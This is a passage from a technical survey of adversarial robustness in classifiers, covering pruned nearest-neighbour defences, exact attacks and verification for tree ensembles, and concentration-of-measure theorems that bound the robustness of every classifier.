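where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of examples, then the vote is reliable everywhere at once, including at places an attacker might choose. The robustness of nearest neighbours then approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always gives the more probable label. For accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly. Setting the unknown constant in the formula to 1 gives a k of about 174 for 2,000 points in two dimensions. For 50,000 MNIST digits it gives about 20,600, or two fifths of the training set. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high to use, and whether robustness really requires them is an open question.

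They therefore proposed a one-neighbour rule that first removes some examples from its training set. The rule gives an example a confident label only if a large majority of its neighbours share that label. In their experiments the threshold was 95 percent, among about 157 neighbours when there were 2,000 examples. The rule always keeps an example if its confident label matches both its original label and the confident label of every example within a distance r. It then deletes as few of the others as it can until no two examples with different labels lie within r of each other. With enough data, the resulting classifier withstands changes of nearly r in the dense parts of the data where one label is clearly more probable.

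Wang and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets. It beat the ordinary one-neighbour rule at every attack budget on a synthetic set of two interlocking crescents and on estimating the age of shellfish from seven measurements. On MNIST 1s and 7s, with 2,000 training images of 784 pixels each, it did slightly worse at small budgets and better at large ones. The tests used older attacks that were weaker than the later exact attack, so the true robust accuracy was probably lower than measured for all the classifiers.

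### Pruning the training set

The Bayes optimal classifier can be fragile. If the more probable label alternates in stripes narrower than the attacker's budget, the Bayes optimal classifier follows the stripes, so an attacker can change its answer everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, and an attacker can never change its answer. Yang and colleagues defined a better target. For a budget r, they chose one set of inputs for each label, with the sets at least 2r apart, to maximise the probability that a random example falls in the set for its label. They proved that a classifier that gives each label to all inputs within distance r of that label's set has the highest robust accuracy possible at that budget. This maximum is the intrinsic robustness of the data over all classifiers.

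Their defence, adversarial pruning, applies the same idea to the training set. It keeps the largest subset of examples in which any two with different labels are more than 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on that subset.

Suppose r = 1 and the training set has three blue points, at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), and three red points, at (6, 1), (7, 2) and (1, 1). The red point at (1, 1) lies within 2 of all three blue points, at distances of 1.41, 1.41 and 1, and no other red and blue points are that close. Pruning could remove these close pairs by deleting the three blue points, but deleting the one red point is enough.

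A single-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a blue input at (1.8, 1) correctly both before and after pruning. Before pruning, the boundary between the blue point at (2, 1) and the red one at (1, 1) ran along the line $x = 1.5$, so moving the input left by just over 0.3 changed its label to red. After pruning, the nearest boundary is halfway between (2, 1) and (6, 1), so the attacker has to move the input by just over 2.2. Deleting the red point does no harm if it was a labelling mistake, but if red inputs do occur around (1, 1), the pruned classifier gets them wrong.

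Finding the smallest deletion is a graph problem. Two examples are connected if they have different labels and lie within 2r of each other, and the aim is to remove the fewest examples that leave no connections. A fast algorithm solves this exactly for two classes. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

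Pruning guarantees robustness only near the stored examples. Suppose an input lies at distance $s$ from its nearest stored example, and the attacker moves it by $t$. The moved input is at most $s + t$ from that example and more than $2r - s - t$ from any example with a different label, so its predicted label cannot change as long as $t \le r - s$. An input further than $r$ from every stored example gets no guarantee, and in high dimensions most inputs may be that far away.

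The table shows how pruning at r = 0.3 affected a one-neighbour classifier. The distances are average l-infinity changes found by the exact attack on inputs the classifier originally classified correctly.

| Task | Examples kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s against 7s | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| Dresses against sandals | 10,477 of 12,000 | 100% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
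| T-shirts against shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Two crescents | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |

On digits and clothes, the gains in distance were between 0.014 and 0.046, far short of the r = 0.3 that Yang and colleagues used to prune the training set. They measured separation in the l-infinity norm but chose neighbours by Euclidean distance, so the guarantee above does not strictly apply, and many test images probably lay far from any stored image. Pruning at r = 0.5 reduced accuracy further, to 81 percent on 1s and 7s, where the distance was 0.118, and to no better than guessing on T-shirts and shirts.

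The large gain on diabetes is less impressive because the pruned one-neighbour classifier was no more accurate than a constant answer, which no attacker can change. A three-neighbour classifier pruned at r = 0.5 gave every patient the same label and also scored 66 percent.

Adversarial training made the one-neighbour classifier easier to fool on eight of nine datasets, probably because the altered examples it adds bring different labels closer together. Pruning the training data removes examples so that different labels are further apart, and it also helped trees. When the task was to tell dresses from sandals, pruning raised the average distance needed to fool a single tree from 0.115 to 0.237, but lowered accuracy from 99.5 to 94 percent.

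### Which methods become robust with enough data

If the classes already lie more than 2r apart, pruning removes nothing and a perfectly robust classifier exists. An ordinary learning method can still fail to find one. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with a histogram classifier, which cuts the input space into cells, divides crowded cells further, and labels each cell by majority vote.

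In their example, positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 and negative ones between 0.5 and 1. A threshold at 0.375 classifies every input correctly, even after any change of up to 0.1. The histogram also classifies every unchanged input correctly, but its cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains a training example, so it gets the negative label by default. An attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.1 can therefore push any positive input above 0.15 into that cell and have it misclassified. If the classes are equally common, the histogram's robust accuracy is 80 percent, and no amount of training data improves it.

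The histogram fails at places where no data falls. These places don't affect accuracy in the classical theory, but an attacker can move an input there. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that a method becomes robust on well-separated classes if, as the sample grows, distant training examples lose their influence everywhere within the attacker's reach. Nearest neighbours meet this condition if k shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the training set, which includes k = 1. This is consistent with the earlier result about small k because well-separated classes have no label noise. Kernel classifiers, which weight every stored example by its distance, meet the condition if the weight falls off fast enough, as Gaussian weighting does.

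For data whose classes overlap, they proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours or such a kernel classifier approaches the highest robust accuracy any classifier could have. On the crescents without noise, with a budget of 0.1, the one-neighbour rule's robust accuracy rose towards 100 percent as the training set grew, while the histogram's settled near 50 percent. With noise and pruning, the one-neighbour rule reached about 80 percent and the histogram about 70 percent.

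Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that, in families of this kind, the training algorithm is mostly responsible for adversarial examples. Their theorems support this for unlimited data but do not establish how much data is enough. The number of examples needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with its dimension, so a nearest-neighbour classifier of photographs could fail for lack of data even if photographs of different classes are well separated, an assumption that a later section tests.

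### Finding the smallest change to a forest

For a single decision tree, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the smallest input change that alters the predicted label, in time proportional to the size of the tree. Suppose a leaf with a different label requires one pixel to be above 0.5 and another to be at most 0.2, and the input's values for these pixels are 0.45 and 0.5. The attacker has to raise the first by just over 0.05 and lower the second by 0.3. The distance to the leaf in the l-infinity norm is the larger of these changes, 0.3. The algorithm computes this distance for every leaf with a different label and takes the smallest.

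Practical models combine tens or hundreds of trees. Each tree contributes the number at the leaf the input reaches, and the sign of the total decides the label. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that deciding whether any input gives such an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. The proof turns each clause of a logic puzzle into a tree that contributes +1 if the input satisfies the clause and a large negative number if it does not. The total is therefore positive only if the input solves the whole puzzle.

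Hard puzzles of this kind need not resemble the forests that people train. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed integer linear program, a type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist. The program has a yes-or-no variable $p$ for each question in the forest and a variable $l_i$ for each leaf, where $l_i$ is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Its constraints force the variables to describe a possible input. If a pixel is below 0.3, for example, it is also below 0.6, so $p_{0.3} \le p_{0.6}$. Each tree has exactly one active leaf, which has to agree with the answers on the path to it. For an input whose total was negative, the last constraint requires

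$$\sum_i v_i\, l_i \ge 0,$$

where $v_i$ is the number at leaf $i$. The solver then minimises the size of the change. All values of a pixel between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same leaves, so the solver only has to consider moving a pixel to the near edge of an interval. The method is exact for the l-infinity and l2 norms, for the sum of all changes, and for the number of changed pixels.

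It can also be slow, and Chen and colleagues found a faster way to prove a lower bound. The crudest bound adds up the values of each tree's most damaging leaf within the budget, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. The first tree contributes +2 if the pixel is above 0.55 and −3 otherwise. The second contributes +2 if it is at most 0.45 and −3 otherwise. Adding the worst leaves gives +4, so an attack might seem to work. But no pixel value meets both conditions, so the highest total the attacker can reach is −1.

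The faster method tracks such conflicts with a graph that connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, they all share a point. An input can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when every two leaves in the set are connected. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes each reachable set as an output configuration of the ensemble. Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups, discard the impossible combinations within each group, and add the groups' worst totals. Stopping after any round of merging gives a valid bound, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer.

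On HIGGS, a large physics dataset, this was about 3,000 times as fast as the integer program and proved a lower bound equal to 79 percent of the exact distance. Exact or nearly exact answers are practical for tree models of a useful size, although trees have no advantage over neural networks in the worst case, since verifying networks with the common ReLU unit is also NP-complete.

### Training trees to be robust

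Chen and colleagues used the exact distances to check both ordinary attacks and a defence that some of them had published earlier. The defence changes how training chooses each question in a tree. Ordinary training picks the question that best separates the examples, while the robust version picks the one that best separates them after an attacker has moved them within a set limit. The table gives average l-infinity distances, with all inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The first column of figures shows the distance a strong black-box attack needed to fool the ordinary trees.

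| Dataset | Ordinary trees, by attack | Ordinary trees, exact | Robust trees, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| MNIST, 2s against 6s | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.313 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.112 |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.015 |

The exact figures for ten-digit MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes, come from only 50 images each, but the black-box attack still clearly missed most of the weakness of ordinary trees on digits. A change of 0.011 is about three of the 255 grey levels in an image file. Robust training raised the exact distance on ten digits 24-fold. For an ensemble of 200 robust trees, Chen and colleagues certified 78 percent accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.2. Verifying each digit took 12.6 seconds, compared with around ten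 minutes for the integer program.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, also pursued provable robustness in this family. Stumps are trees with a single question, and for them the exact worst case is nearly as easy to compute as for a linear model. Each stump looks at one coordinate, so grouping the stumps by coordinate turns the score into a sum of separate step functions $g_j(x_j)$. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker choose every coordinate independently, and the lowest score within the budget is

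$$\sum_{j} \min_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} g_j(x_j + \delta_j).$$

Computing each minimum requires checking only the thresholds within ε of $x_j$. Deeper trees are harder because one tree can test different coordinates, so the attacker can't optimize each coordinate separately.

Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees to tell 2s from 6s, and before adding each tree they attacked the ensemble by changing up to 28 pixels by any amount. The final model had been trained on over 11 million altered digits. It made slightly fewer errors on unaltered digits than the original ensemble, which was trained without altered ones (0.20 against 0.25 percent), and it was the hardest model in their comparison to fool by changing only a few pixels. But it was easier to fool than the original ensemble when changes were measured in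 the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

### Trees against networks

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the undefended families on the same task, using 100 digits that every model classified correctly. Boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network with three hidden layers all had error rates of 0.20 to 0.25 percent. The trees were the easiest to fool in all four norms, even compared with linear models that had an error rate of 1.5 percent. The distances to the nearest adversarial example were exact for the trees and the linear models. For the network they came from gradient descent, which can overestimate them, so the network may have been less robust than it appeared. The result also counts against the idea that adversarial examples come mainly from linearity, because boosted trees are highly nonlinear.

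Djilani and colleagues found no consistent winner on tabular data, where trees are most popular. In their comparison, a random forest that had partly resisted a direct attack failed on examples made against a neural network. An exact solver would have found those weaknesses without using examples from another model. Kantchelian's program can also include some of the rules that make a table valid, such as a requirement that exactly one of several columns equals 1.

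Changing the family does not remove the weakness, and an undefended forest can be worse than a network. But the weakness can be measured exactly in these families, and trees can also be trained against it and the result verified. On images, the accuracy lost to the defence varies with how similar the classes are. Nearest neighbours with a pruned training set lost one point of accuracy on 1s and 7s and 3.5 points on T-shirts and shirts, while the distance to an adversarial example grew only slightly. Robust trees gained far more on digits, but MNIST's pixels are mostly black or white, so a threshold near the middle can leave a wide margin on both sides. Colour photographs have few such pixels, so success on digits is weak evidence that trees would do as well on photographs.

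## Theorems that bound every classifier

The limits described so far depend on the model family. For example, the distance between the class averages limits the robustness of a linear classifier, but not necessarily that of a quadratic one. In 2018 several groups proved limits that hold for every classifier. Their proofs make assumptions about the data rather than about the classifier, and rely on concentration of measure, which is easiest to see on a sphere.

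### Concentration of measure

The northern hemisphere covers half the surface of a globe. Adding a strip just south of the equator, a tenth of the globe's radius in width, brings the share up to 55 percent. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same strip brings it up to at least 94.8 percent. This follows from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, take from the geometry literature. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the points within a distance ε of a half-sphere, measured along the surface, make up at least

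$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the whole.

The strip covers so much of the sphere because a point's height above the equator is only one of its $n$ coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly every point therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator, for any choice of north pole.

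By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a round cap grows the least of all sets covering the same share of the surface when one adds every point within ε. A half-sphere is a round cap, so no other set covering half the surface grows less. Scattered patches have more edge and grow more. If a classifier mislabels any region of noticeable size, most points are close to that region, whatever its shape.

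### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, used this to link a classifier's error rate to its robustness. In their task, mentioned earlier, a classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that it misclassifies, $\mu(E)$ the share of the sphere they cover, and $d(E)$ the average l2 distance from a random point to the nearest of them. Then, approximately,

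$$d(E) \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

Suppose the error rate is 1 percent. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1 percent of the surface reaches only 11.5 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, heights above the equator are nearly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the top 1 percent begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.104. That is six degrees from the equator, near which almost all the points lie. The average distance to the nearest error therefore cannot exceed about 0.104.

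Gilmer and colleagues only sketched the proof, using the normal approximation. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a bound that does not use the approximation. In the same case, this bound is 0.19.

Better accuracy increases the distance very slowly. Doubling it from 0.104 requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. One network that Gilmer and colleagues trained made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping the altered point on the same sphere so that its true label could not change. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. An error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow an average distance of about 0.23. They also trained 60 models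 of three designs, and in all of them the measured distance was close to the largest that the error rate allowed.

The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, such as the rule mentioned earlier that uses only a point's distance from the centre. One of the three designs could represent this rule. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is the input after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million examples, all 500 values did. After training on one million, more than half of them were outside the range, although the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. Values that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical point, and an attacker can move the point along the axes where they don't.

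Nearest neighbours do much worse. Two random points on the outer sphere are about $1.3\sqrt{2} = 1.84$ apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about $\sqrt{1+1.69} = 1.64$ from a random point on the inner one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore fails on the outer sphere. Robust classification is possible on this data, but whether a classifier achieves it depends on its family and the amount of training data.

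On MNIST, an error rate alone implies much less about how close the errors are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1 percent of the digits and lay at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away.

### Data from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a bound that applies even to perfect classifiers. They assumed that images come from a generator, a function $g$ that turns a latent vector into an image. The latent vector is a list of $d$ numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Many image-generating networks work this way, and the numbers may jointly control features such as the lighting or the shape of an object.

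The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest version of the assumption, there is a number $L$, called the Lipschitz constant, such that

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|_2$$

for any two latent vectors $z$ and $z'$. Moving a latent vector by a distance $t$ then moves the image by at most $Lt$. The classifier $f$ can be anything. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so an attack succeeds if it changes the label that $f$ gives, whether or not that label was right.

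The main tool is an isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, in which half-spaces play the part of caps. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let $A$ be any set of latent vectors with probability $\Phi(a)$, and let $A_t$ be the set of all vectors within distance $t$ of it. Then

$$P(A_t) \ge \Phi(a+t),$$

with equality if $A$ is a half-space. The dimension $d$ does not appear in the formula.

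The proof for a budget η runs as follows.

1. Sort the latent vectors by the label that $f$ gives to the image they produce. Let $B_i$ be the set of vectors whose images get label $i$.
2. Pick a label $i$ and let $A$ be all the vectors outside $B_i$. Write its probability as $\Phi(a_i)$.
3. Expand $A$ by a distance of η/L. By the inequality, the expanded set has a probability of at least $\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)$.
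4. The expanded set consists of $A$ and the part of $B_i$ that lies within η/L of $A$. That part therefore has a probability of at least $\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)-\Phi(a_i)$.
5. Each vector in that part is within η/L of a vector whose image gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are at most η apart.
6. The sets $B_i$ do not overlap, so their contributions add up. The share of images whose label an attacker can change within the budget is at least

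$$\sum_{i}\left[\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)-\Phi(a_i)\right].$$

If no label covers more than half of the images, this share is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For η = 2L, this gives 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or about 83 percent. The simplified formula gives a weaker bound than the sum, as the table shows. Each figure is a lower bound, for any classifier, on the share of images whose label an attacker can change.

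| Change allowed | No label above half, simplified formula | Two equally common labels | Ten equally common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5L | no guarantee | 38% | 63% |
| L | 24% | 68% | 89% |
| 2L | 83% | 95% | 99.5% |

Robustness gets harder with more labels because the attacker succeeds by reaching any of the others.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the size of the images. A latent vector has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, since it has $d$ entries whose squares average 1. Suppose the images are scaled to have that same average length and L is 1. With 100 latent dimensions, a typical image has a length of 10, and 2L is a fifth of that length. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical length is 100, and 2L is 2 percent of it. The theorem therefore guarantees small adversarial examples only if the generator has many latent dimensions and L stays far below $\sqrt{d}$.

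The result extends to real images that such a generator only approximates. If moving the generated images an average distance of δ would turn their distribution into the real one, the bound on average robustness rises by δ. With two equally common labels, the average distance to a change of label is then at most 0.80L + δ.

### Which classifier is the most robust

Suppose a classifier splits the latent space in half, with one label where the first entry $z_1$ is positive and the other where it is negative. The distance from a latent vector to the boundary is then $|z_1|$, which is below 2 with a probability of 95 percent. This equals the figure in the table, so no classifier with two equally common labels can do better in latent space. If the generator also stretches every latent distance by exactly L, the same holds for images. The boundary may still be very curved in pixel space, because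 the generator is usually not linear.

Classifiers with other boundary shapes can be far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues compare the flat boundary with a checkerboard that divides the latent space into unit cells with alternating labels. In 100 dimensions, a latent change of 0.05 can alter the label for at least 99.4 percent of vectors with the checkerboard, but only 4 percent with the flat boundary. Each cell has 100 pairs of opposite sides, so almost every vector is close to at least one side.

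The attacks in the proof produce other images that the generator could have made. An attacker who can change pixels freely may need a smaller change. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a modified classifier limits this advantage to a factor of two. The classifier first replaces an input $x'$ with the closest image the generator can produce, $g(z^*)$, and classifies that. Suppose the attacker reached $x'$ by moving a generated image $g(z)$ a distance $s$. No generated image is closer to $x'$ than $g(z^*)$, so $g(z^*)$ is also within $s$ of $x'$ and at most $2s$ from $g(z)$. To change the classification, the attacker must therefore move the input at least half as far as an attacker restricted to generated images would. In practice, a defender has to learn the generator and search it for the closest image. Shafahi and colleagues list a defence built on a generative model among those that later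 attacks broke.

### Changes that fool two classifiers at once

The same argument predicts shared adversarial examples. Take two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and suppose that no label covers more than half of the images even after adding δ to its share. For at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}-2\delta$$

of the images, a single change of size η alters both predictions. If each classifier has an error rate of 1 percent, they disagree on at most 2 percent of the images, and a change of 2L fools both on at least 79 percent. At error rates of 5 percent, the guarantee falls to 63 percent.

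The proof uses the set of latent vectors that neither classifier labels $i$. Under the assumptions, this set contains at least half of all latent vectors, so nearly every vector that both classifiers label $i$ is close to a vector in the set. The two classifiers may give the altered image different new labels.

This is the theorem on transfer mentioned in the section on the 2016 experiments, and it would apply to a decision tree and a neural network as well as to two networks. It guarantees only that some change fools both models, so an attacker with access to one model might still find a change that fools only that one. The theorem is therefore compatible with the wide differences in transfer between designs and attacks described earlier, but it does not explain them.

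### How far networks are from the bound

Fawzi and colleagues computed their bound for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. Their generator was a DCGAN, an early image-generating network, with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the distance within which an attacker can change the label for a quarter of the images. Each distance is a fraction of the average length of an image or, in the latent column, of a latent vector.

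| Classifier | Test error | Change to the latent vector | Change to another generated image | Any change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, bound for every classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, bound for every classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
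| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

On SVHN, the bound is 0.36 and the best network reaches 0.014, about 1/26 of the bound. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network reaches 0.002, which is 1/50 of the bound, and the ordinary networks reach less than 1/400 of it. The measured distances come from an attack, so the true ones may be even smaller.

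The theorem therefore does not explain why such tiny changes fool these networks. A classifier 50 times as robust as the best one on CIFAR-10 would not contradict it. Such a classifier may not exist, though, because the bound is only an upper limit and may be much too high. In latent space, where the bound does not depend on smoothness, the best SVHN network reaches about two fifths of it and the best CIFAR-10 network over a fifth. Most of the gap therefore comes from converting latent distances into image distances. The conversion assumes that a small latent step changes the image as much as possible, but most steps probably change it less. Fawzi and colleagues also consider this part of the bound loose.

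Part of the gap is due to training. Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet ten times as hard to fool on the same images, although its test error rose from 3.9 to 16 percent. A limit that applies to every classifier cannot explain a difference between two networks of the same design.

### Classifiers that make some errors

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument about spheres to any space in which measure concentrates, using the error-region definition of an adversarial example. They describe a space by its concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the total probability.

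If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half lie further away, and call this set S. Expanding S by b leaves out at most α(b) of the inputs, which is less than the error rate, so the expanded set must contain an error. That error is within b of some point in S, which contradicts the choice of S. Expanding the set of inputs within b of an error in the same way shows that an attacker who can move further can reach an error from nearly all inputs.

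The theorem covers any distribution whose concentration function is known. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the normal distribution, the cube, the set of all permutations and every distribution with independent coordinates. For independent coordinates, they measure a change by the number of coordinates the attacker alters. At least

$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}$$

of the inputs are then within $b$ altered coordinates of the error region $E$. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1 percent, altering 304 coordinates is enough for 99 percent of the inputs. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises this to 430. With a million coordinates and an error rate of 1 percent, the attacker needs to alter about 3,040, or 0.3 percent of them. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so these numbers do not carry over to images.

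An existence proof of this kind does not show that attackers can find adversarial examples efficiently. For distributions with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time whenever the error rate is not negligible.

### Perfect classifiers on a cube

Shafahi and colleagues treated an image as a point in a cube whose $n$ coordinates each run from 0 to 1. They made no assumption about errors, but they assumed that the probability density of each class $c$ never exceeds some number $U_c$, which limits how tightly the class can be packed. The density is 1 everywhere if the class is spread evenly over the cube, and larger where its images are concentrated. They used the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds if the altered image gets any label other than the original image's class.

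Suppose the classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube. The rest then has a volume of at least a half. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that nearly all of the cube lies within ε of that part, and the points that do not are the only safe ones. Multiplying their volume by $U_c$ gives the largest probability that an image of class $c$ is safe. In the l2 norm, the probability that it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least

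$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If $U_c$ and ε are both 1, this is 99.97 percent in any number of dimensions. A change of 1 is small in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where opposite corners of the cube are 55.4 apart.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. (Shafahi and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.) For a budget of 1.74, the l2 length computed earlier for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee once $U_c$ reaches about two billion. A class exceeds that density even if its images spread evenly over 99.3 percent of the range of each coordinate, because $0.993^{-3072}$ is more than two billion. If they use only half of each range, the formula gives no guarantee below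 a budget of about 18.4, a third of the distance between opposite corners of the cube.

The formula is also weak in the l-infinity norm, where it is the same as in the l2 norm and guarantees nothing at a budget of 0.03, even if $U_c$ is 1. A sharper version helps when a label covers little of the cube. If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube and the classifier assigns its label to exactly that region, at least 22 percent of the class's images have an adversarial example within 0.03.

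High dimension alone does not make a task vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the l2 change needed to fool every classifier. The l2 length of the image also doubles, so the best possible robustness relative to that length stays the same. But ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to a weakness of training.

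Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many coordinates. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the data is at least partly responsible, because photographs vary in more ways and so should be less localised. The result is consistent with that explanation, but because the experiment compares trained networks, it could also reflect how much harder photographs are to learn.

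The table compares the four main results.

| Result | Premise about the data | Premise about the classifier | Conclusion | Definition of an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere in $n$ dimensions | Some error | For a fixed error rate, the average distance to an error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Error region |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Made by a smooth generator from normal latent vectors | No label covers more than half of the images | A change of 2L alters the label of at least 83% of images | Prediction change |
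| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Measure concentrates in the chosen distance | Error rate above α(b) | More than half of the inputs are within b of an error, and nearly all within a somewhat larger budget | Error region |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density of each class on the cube is at most $U_c$ | The label covers at most half of the cube | If $U_c$ is not too large, most images of the class are misclassified or close to another label | Corrupted instance |

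The definitions used by Fawzi's and Shafahi's groups make their results apply to perfect classifiers. When an attack on a perfect classifier succeeds, the altered image may belong to another class, like the grey square that an attacker darkened from 0.51 to 0.49. In that case, the classifier has made no mistake, and the two theorems show that most images lie close to the boundary between the classes.

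### Would the theorems also apply to people?

The theorem about generators would apply to a person sorting photographs into cats and dogs as much as to a neural network, yet people do not seem to change their minds after tiny alterations to a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people can only be fooled by large changes, then natural images cannot come from the kind of generator the theorem assumes, one that is very smooth and has very many latent dimensions.

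For example, a smooth generator with normal latent vectors can turn a cat into a dog gradually, passing through pictures that are partly both. If the latent vectors have enough dimensions, nearly every picture the generator produces is a small step from one that a person would label differently. Real photographs of cats are rarely so close to being photographs of dogs. Using a separate generator for each class would avoid the problem, since the combination can jump from cats to dogs without producing intermediate pictures.

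The reply leaves the theorem intact but makes it less useful for explaining adversarial examples, because if natural images don't meet its premise, it doesn't limit neural networks on those images either. The computed bounds don't require rejecting the premise. With 100 latent dimensions, they allow changes of a tenth to a third of the image's length, which might well fool a person too. Fawzi and colleagues also note that their bound concerns the length of a change, not whether people would notice it. Later sections cover experiments on people and measurements of whether real images meet such premises.

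Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, dropped the assumption about the data. They counted every possible image of a given size equally, and considered any label that a classifier gives to at most half of them. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, their formula implies that changing 529 of the 150,528 colour values is enough to alter the label of more than 95 percent of the images given such a label. This limit is close to the best possible, because a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above the midpoint comes within a constant factor of it.

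They point out that their bound must apply to people, and describe a setup that would test this. A person looks at images on a monitor and labels each one or leaves it unlabelled, while a computer stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same answer. Almost all possible images look like static, so the person leaves most of them unlabelled. The labelled images then make up less than half of the total, and an attacker can turn most of them into unlabelled ones by changing a few hundred coordinates.

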